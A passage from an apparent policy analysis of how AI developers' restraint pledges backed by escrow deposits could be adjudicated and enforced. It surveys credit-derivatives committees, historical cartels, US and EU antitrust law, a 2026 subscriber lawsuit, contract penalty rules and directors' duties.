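The review recommended adding up to three independent members, and BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024) reports broad market support for the idea. On a committee of fifteen, three independents would need a fourth vote to block a decision, because the other twelve make up exactly the 80 percent needed to pass it. The reviewers thought three voting together would be enough.

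Reform has been slow. In July 2025 the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees handed control of their rules to a separate governance committee of 18 firms, which cannot take part in their decisions (O'Malia 2025, *Strengthening DC Governance*). *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees 2026), a draft from March, would make the committees take up questions about widely traded names automatically and try to publish fuller reasons for their decisions.

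AI developers could not simply copy these committees. A committee considers only evidence that is public or that it can publish, so it may be unable to rule that a credit event happened even when one did. An adjudicator with the same rule would miss most breaches of AI pledges, because a secret training run, unlike most defaults, leaves no public trail.

The voting rule would also work badly among AI companies. Buyers and sellers of credit protection want opposite results, so a firm that votes for its own profit has opponents on the same committee. If four AI companies judged a fifth, all four would want to rule against it, because each would benefit from a weaker rival even if none received a share of the deposit. The outside panel, with its vetted pool, random selection and fixed timetable, is the better model for AI companies.

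### Leaving while a case is open

A signer that expects to lose may try to withdraw before the ruling. If withdrawal took effect immediately and released the deposit, a signer that broke its pledge could avoid the penalty by leaving. The contract therefore has to let the panel rule on anything a company did before it left. It should also cover subsidiaries and any company that receives a signer's models or chips.

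Suppose a company must give 90 days' notice to withdraw, and the escrow agent keeps its deposit until the notice period and any open case have ended. If tying up money costs 10 percent a year, the notice period costs a company with a $10 billion deposit about $250 million. A company that withdraws for honest reasons must pay this too, so a longer notice period would make developers less willing to sign.

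A rival could abuse the rule by making a weak accusation just before a company's deposit was due back. Thirty extra days in escrow would cost that company about $80 million. The panel could require a signer that brought a baseless case to cover that cost. Evaluators and employees should be exempt, or they would stop reporting what they saw.

If the pledge needs all five signers and one gives notice of withdrawal, everyone knows it will end in 90 days, so the escrow agent must hold the remaining deposits past that date, as with a release clause. The remaining companies can continue if the pledge needs only four.

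### From accusation to payment

Suppose five developers have each put $10 billion in escrow and agreed not to use a new frontier model in capability research until 60 days after training ends. Developer D starts using its model on day 15. Ten days later, on a Monday, an embedded evaluator finds records of this. The main deadlines in the timetable below come from the outside panels in the credit-derivatives market.

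| Days after the accusation | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the records to the panel's secretary, who informs all five signers. The escrow agent blocks any refund to D. |
| 1 | Possible panel members disclose their conflicts. An emergency arbitrator orders D to preserve its records and stop using the model in capability research. |
| 4 | The panel, a retired judge and two engineers, meets both sides and settles the exact question. |
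| 7 | D gives notice that it is withdrawing. The notice takes 90 days, so the case continues. |
| 9 | Both sides submit written arguments. D claims it was doing safety research, which the contract allows. |
| 11 | The panel questions D's engineers and the evaluator in private. |
| 16 | By two votes to one, the panel finds a breach. It publishes its reasons without D's trade secrets. |
| 21 | D appeals, alleging that one of the engineers once advised a rival. |
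| 25 | An appeal judge finds that the engineer disclosed this work on day 1 and that D did not object then. The appeal fails. |
| 28 | The escrow agent, which has confirmed the order in person and waited three days, pays out the deposit. |

The contract caps the payout to each of the other four companies at $500 million, so together they get $2 billion. The remaining $8 billion goes to the national treasury named in the contract.

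The emergency order on day 1 matters almost as much as the ruling. D used the model for 11 days instead of the 45 it had planned. If each day of lead is worth a day's revenue at $65 billion a year, D gained about $2 billion, compared with $8 billion if nobody had noticed. If evaluators catch half of all cheats and the panel rules against every cheat they catch, cheating breaks even on average with a deposit of just under $10 billion, so D's was barely large enough. Without the emergency order, D would have kept using the model until the ruling, and the break-even deposit would have been about $12.6 billion. It would be $16 billion if a cheat that was caught could still keep its full 45-day lead.

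The emergency order would also have cost D little if D had been innocent, since it only required D to do what it had already promised. But if D had instead promised to keep its training runs below a certain size, an order to stop a run could halt legitimate work. By the same measure, 15 lost days would cost D about $2.7 billion, so the arbitrator should demand stronger evidence before issuing such an order.

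The panel might also miss its deadline. In the credit-derivatives market, the committee must then choose a new outside panel. An AI contract could require the same, and keep the deposit and the emergency order in place until the new panel rules.

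## Competition law and contract law

An adjudicator's ruling has no force if the contract behind it is illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they make or sell, and a restraint pledge is, on its face, such an agreement.

A price-fixing cartel has the same payoff structure as the running example. All its members do better if everyone keeps prices high, but each does better still by undercutting the rest, so they need a penalty to hold the group together. However, a cartel gains at its customers' expense, while developers that pledge restraint hope to avoid a disaster that would hurt their customers too. Much of the legal argument is about whether judges may take that difference into account.

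### How cartels used fines and deposits

In September 1926 the steel industries of Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar agreed to limit their output. Each national group had a fixed share of the total as its quota and paid $1 into a common fund for every ton it produced. A group that exceeded its quota owed a fine of $4 for each extra ton, and one that fell short received $2 for each missing ton, up to a limit.

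The fine deterred overproduction only while an extra ton earned less than $4. German demand boomed in 1927, and the German mills found it worthwhile to exceed their quota and pay the fines. They then complained that they were financing their rivals, and the other members, who could not run the cartel without Germany, agreed to reduce the fines. The agreement collapsed in the Depression, and the cartel that replaced it in 1933 controlled only exports. A pledge with a fixed deposit could fail the same way, because the signer that gains most from racing may also be the one the others most need to keep.

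German cartels often took deposits as well. Each member handed over signed bills of exchange, which the cartel could cash if the member broke the rules. In 1897 Germany's highest court upheld a contract of this type among Saxon wood-pulp makers and let them collect penalties from a member that had sold outside their joint sales office. A 1923 decree then required cartels to get permission from the president of a special Cartel Court before cashing a member's security. For a time, Germany therefore had both courts that would enforce a restraint contract between competitors and a public official who checked each forfeiture, neither of which the developers have.

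Another cartel of the period limited quality. From 1924 the leading makers of light bulbs, organised through a Swiss company called Phoebus, agreed that household bulbs should last about 1,000 hours, although many had lasted longer. Members sent samples to a central laboratory and paid fines if their bulbs burned for too long. The cartel is an uncomfortable precedent for a pledge that caps test scores, because the pledge would use testing and fines in much the same way.

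Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed dozens of studies of cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating destroyed fewer of them than economists had expected. More often, they ended because new producers entered the market or members could not agree on how to adjust their terms when conditions changed. Both problems would be severe in AI, where outsiders are a few months behind and the value of a lead changes quickly. Members of successful cartels invested in monitoring one another, which gives some support for spending heavily on evaluators.

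### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and judges use two main methods to identify them.

An agreement between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output is illegal *per se*, or automatically, if it has no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts do not consider the size of the rivals' market or whether their motives were good. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years for individuals.

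Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants may then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

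The choice of method may decide a case about a pacing pledge. Holland & Knight, an American law firm that analysed pacing agreements after Amodei's September essay, thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement once a court has classed it as a naked restriction on output. Its example of safer wording is a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own development timetable, which is safer because it includes no promise to slow down.

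### How a court might judge a pacing pledge

In his June article for Lawfare, Felstead called a coordinated pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A plaintiff must first prove that an agreement exists, and the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and consequences for defection, are also proof of an agreement. An assurance contract makes the agreement even easier to prove, because each signer's obligation expressly depends on its rivals signing.

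The developers would ask for the rule of reason. One way to argue for it is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. If five developers ran a joint testing programme, they might defend a rule against releasing a model while the programme is testing it. A year-long limit on training would be much harder to defend as part of the programme. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia asked for a strict version of this doctrine in comments to the federal agencies. They argued that a restraint does not qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project or makes it easier.

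Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990 the Court condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers seeking higher fees for defending the poor, although higher fees might well have improved the defence their clients received.

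Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to the transactions. The developers could also argue that safety is part of a product's quality, so a slower but safer model is a better product. But buyers can already choose a more cautious developer. The argument that they need protection from everyone's models, including ones they never use, concerns harm outside the market, and the Court refused to consider that kind of argument from the engineers.

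The closest American precedent I know of for an agreement to slow innovation is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution-control devices. The companies had presented their work as a cooperative programme to solve a public problem. They settled without admitting guilt and agreed not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. The legal theory requires only an agreement to develop something more slowly, so it could also cover a pacing pledge, even though the pledge would delay a hazard rather than a protection against one.

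| Arrangement | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| One developer slows down alone | No | Lawful |
| Developers jointly ask for a law | Yes, but only to petition government | Generally protected |
| Developers share attack data and test methods | Yes | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Developers adopt a safety standard for new models | Yes | Probably rule of reason |
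| Each developer signs with the same auditor, which can order pauses | A court may infer one | Uncertain |
| Developers sign a pledge to pace, backed by deposits | Yes, in writing | Possibly illegal automatically |
| Developers obey a law that limits training | No | Lawful |

A safety standard is easier to defend than a start date, because a developer that meets the standard early can keep developing and competing. Holland & Knight describe a version with capability checkpoints. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass set alignment tests before further development. But companies can also use standards as cover for self-interest. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), employees of a boiler-control maker had used their positions on a standards committee to have a rival's safety device declared unsafe.

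Developers that use a common auditor may still be found to have an agreement with each other. Casinos in Atlantic City allegedly fixed room rates without talking to each other, by all using one supplier's pricing software. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived the case against them in July, partly because each casino allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying confidential data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas the year before. Developers that signed separate contracts with one auditor or escrow agent would know exactly who else had signed, since the assurance contract's threshold requires it.

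### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in Northern California. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic* (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The plaintiffs argue that the companies made most of their agreement in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement as an earlier stage of the coordination. The injury they claim is that subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would have under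 competition.

The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but they object to rivals acting together, which they call a "shortcut" around each company's own responsibility (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down alone for safety, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption.

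The case has moved slowly. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the request to separate. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies broke the law.

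The plaintiffs must prove that there was a binding commitment, and approving of an essay is weak evidence of one. They must also show that subscribers lost something. The Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed it because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. A signed restraint pledge would prove the commitment and help the plaintiffs show a loss, since it would state how long the signers had agreed to wait.

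Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their loss, and they can collect all of it from any one of the conspirators, who has no right to make the others contribute. Suppose three signers have 20 million American subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, and a court finds that a year's slowdown cut the value of the service by 10 percent. The loss is $480 million and the damages are $1.44 billion. If one unit in the running example is $1 billion, as in the estimate of refund bonuses, each member of a three-firm pledge gains only $1 billion, so a signer that had to pay the whole judgment would have done better to race.

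### Is a refund bonus a payment for delay?

Drug companies have paid rivals to postpone competing products. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Federal Trade Commission accused Solvay, which sold a patented testosterone gel, of paying makers of cheaper versions to stay off the market until 2015. The companies said they were settling a patent dispute and that the money was for other services. The Supreme Court held that a large, unexplained payment of this kind can violate antitrust law even if the patent might have kept the rivals out. It declined to presume such deals illegal and told courts to judge them under the rule of reason.

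A refund bonus differs from Solvay's payments because a developer receives it only if the pledge fails, when nobody has delayed anything. Solvay also gained from keeping its rivals out, whereas a charity or government sponsoring a pledge sells no competing model. If the pledge succeeds, the sponsor pays nothing, and a plaintiff would attack the pledge itself. The bonus might then be used as evidence of how the signers came to agree, and the sponsor could also be sued for organising them.

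Other payments described earlier are closer to *Actavis*. If four signers each paid a reluctant developer 1.5 to join them, they would be paying a competitor to hold back its products, with no patent involved. The Court treated a deal like this more harshly in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). A local company that prepared law students for the bar exam paid a national one a share of its revenue, and the national company stayed out of Georgia. The Court found the arrangement illegal on its face. Sharing a forfeited deposit among the remaining signers looks similar, as does the steel cartel's fund. This is one more reason to send forfeited money to a treasury.

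### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more explicit than the Sherman Act. It prohibits, among others, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pledge to train fewer models arguably limits all four. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for a violation.

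The European Commission has already punished an agreement about technology that did not involve prices. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission does not need a signed contract to act. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), in a discussion of pricing software, quotes the Commission's view that it need only show concerted practices or an exchange of information.

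An agreement can escape the ban if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves room for competition. European law also has a special exemption for joint research, on the rationale that companies with complementary skills produce more research and release new products sooner (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Signers of a restraint pledge promise less research and later products, so they would have to argue that an avoided disaster counts as progress, and they would carry the burden of proof.

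### Possible legal protection

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. That statement does not cover development pace or release dates. The agencies can speed up the process when they choose to, as in 2020, when they promised to answer pandemic requests about medical supplies within seven days.

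A letter binds only the agency that wrote it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, although judges may find the agency's reasoning persuasive. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most respondents opposed a formal exemption and many wanted guidance or letters of this kind. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected that agencies have no expertise in weighing lost competition against other benefits, and that allowing such a trade-off once would invite many more such claims.

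The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, gives some joint research limited protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. Five developers could use the act for a joint safety laboratory. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to stop them misusing one another's secrets. A promise to slow one's own capability work restricts research outside the venture, so the act would protect the laboratory but generally not the promise, which needs protection more.

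Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Requests seem to have grown since then. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create an exemption that stops everyone else from suing.

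Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes fairly close to an antitrust exemption for AI restraint pledges. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to prepare for threats to national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials must run the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. Nobody has used it for AI, and officials would have to explain why national defence required American companies to develop a strategic technology more slowly.

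If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified capability, Felstead notes, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Most of the assurance contract would also be unnecessary, since the law would decide who had to take part. A middle course would be a statute that authorises the contract, requires its text to be filed publicly, appoints an official to supervise it, and sets a date on which the antitrust protection ends.

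The signers of the White House accord promised internal controls and outside auditors, which each company can arrange alone, so the accord creates little antitrust risk and offers no protection for riskier pledges. Presidential approval would not be enough to protect those. In the 1930s the major American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it and the companies had not followed that procedure.

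Courts also generally refuse to enforce a promise that breaks antitrust law, and Article 101 makes a prohibited agreement void. A developer that broke its pledge could therefore ask a judge to order the escrow agent to return its deposit, arguing that the pledge was an illegal cartel. It would be admitting that it had joined a cartel, but it might take that risk to recover $10 billion. The deposit fully deters cheating only if the signers settle the antitrust question before anyone pays in.

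### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, sees a different danger in these requests. He argued that the companies were asking for barriers that would shield them from challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. David Sacks has made a similar charge of regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

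Gan's model of three labs gives the critics some support. In the model, much of the research spending serves only to take a commercial prize from the other labs. If all three cut back together, each saves money and keeps roughly the same chance of winning. Such a pact could be profitable even if AI posed no danger, so a developer's willingness to sign does not prove that it is worried about safety.

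A voluntary pledge, however, does little to protect its signers from competition, because outsiders earn more than the signers and catch up with them. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that restrict output have the same trouble with new producers. Challengers are more threatened by a law that imposes the same auditing costs on everyone, or by a charge on outsiders like the one that small cigarette makers fought. Legislators can reduce that threat by applying the rules only to developers above a certain size. Small developers would then avoid the costs until they had grown enough to be dangerous, though a fast-growing one might resent having to meet the rules just as it caught up.

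Former officials dispute the need for an exemption. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also finds that current law allows more joint safety work than the argument over waivers implies.

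These replies are convincing about testing, incident reports and shared defences, but they do not address the case of a developer that would stop training if its rivals did. Kanter says that companies need not coordinate to deliver safe products. This is true if the danger comes from each company's own product and each can remove it without an unacceptable loss, but in the example, a developer that paces alone loses 5.

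The terms of a pledge can make critics' suspicion of a cartel less plausible. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers would increase the supply of existing models and probably lower their price, whereas a cartel restricts supply to raise prices. An open invitation to join on equal terms and a ban on discussing prices or customers would also help. These terms would not make the pledge lawful, but they would give a judge or a senator evidence beyond the signers' good intentions.

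### Penalties and deposits

A pledge that complies with competition law may still be unenforceable under contract law. US courts compensate the victims of a broken contract and normally refuse to punish the party that broke it. Companies may agree in advance on a sum to be paid on breach, called liquidated damages, if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. Courts treat a sum much larger than any plausible loss as a penalty and won't enforce it. Calling the money a deposit does not necessarily change the test.

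This complicates deposits, because deterrence and compensation require different amounts. To deter cheating, a deposit must exceed g/p, the gain from cheating divided by the chance of losing the deposit. Compensation depends only on what the other signers lose from a breach, which is 3 each in the running example.

| Signers | Combined loss of the others when one cheats | Deposit needed if half of cheats lose it | Lowest chance of forfeiture at which the deposit stays within the loss |
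|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 83% |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 56% |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 42% |

With five signers and even odds of being caught, a deposit of 10 is less than the loss of 12, and the signers can defend it as compensation. With three signers, the same deposit is well above the loss. Raising the deposit to make up for undetected breaches makes economic sense, but to a judge it looks like making one offender pay for others who escaped. Better monitoring therefore allows a smaller deposit that is easier to defend in court.

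The defence can be weaker if the money goes to someone other than the signers. In the earlier example of a $10 billion deposit, $8 billion went to a national treasury, and that payment is hard to describe as compensation for the other signers.

Other legal systems enforce penalties more readily. In a 2015 UK Supreme Court case, the seller of a stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group had promised not to compete with it, and would lose later payments worth tens of millions of dollars if he did. The court upheld the clause, holding that a term is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that this interest need not be limited to compensation. English courts are stricter about large deposits. In a 1993 case from Jamaica, the judges made a bank return a 25 percent deposit on a land sale because 10 percent was customary. German law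 generally stops judges from reducing a penalty that a merchant has agreed to in the course of business. Chinese courts can reduce a penalty that greatly exceeds the loss, and often consider it excessive if it is more than 30 percent above the loss.

Signers could choose English law and have arbitrators decide disputes. Most countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. A court may refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy, and the EU's highest court has ruled that this includes breaches of Article 101. Arbitration may therefore let signers avoid a strict rule on penalties, but it cannot make an illegal pledge enforceable.

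Another approach is to treat the deposit as a fixed exit fee, which a signer could pay at any time to end its obligations. Companies planning a merger agree on similar break-up fees, which can be large. AT&T paid $3 billion in cash and handed over radio spectrum after regulators blocked its purchase of T-Mobile USA in 2011. But a company that can lawfully buy its way out may feel less shame in leaving. A developer that cheats in secret will not pay the fee voluntarily, so the contract would still need damages for undeclared breaches.

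### Directors' duties

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to act with care and in what they honestly believe are the interests of the company and its shareholders. A director might worry that promising to forgo revenue, and risking billions on the promise, would breach these duties. But judges rarely second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. A board could reasonably conclude that a general slowdown protects the company from a disaster, a lawsuit or harsher regulation. Because the pledge binds no one until enough companies sign, the board would not be agreeing to lose ground to the other signers.

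OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic have even more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, but their founders control most of the votes and could outvote shareholders who objected.

Antitrust law could remove this protection. Delaware's courts do not excuse directors who knowingly make their company break the law, even if they expect it to profit. If counsel advised that a pledge was probably an illegal cartel and the board signed anyway, the directors could be personally liable. Holland & Knight list fiduciary duties among the risks of pacing. A favourable review letter might matter more to a cautious board for reducing this liability risk than for its effect on the government.

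Directors may also resist pledges that limit their future judgement. In a 2003 merger case, *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare*, Delaware's Supreme Court struck down terms that locked a board into a deal even after a better offer appeared. Companies routinely sign long contracts, and a year's pledge is unlikely to fall under that ruling. Still, lawyers might ask for a clause that lets the board withdraw if its duties require it. If a rival's sudden success were enough to invoke that clause, the signer could withdraw when its pledge mattered most, so a signer that uses the clause should forfeit its deposit.
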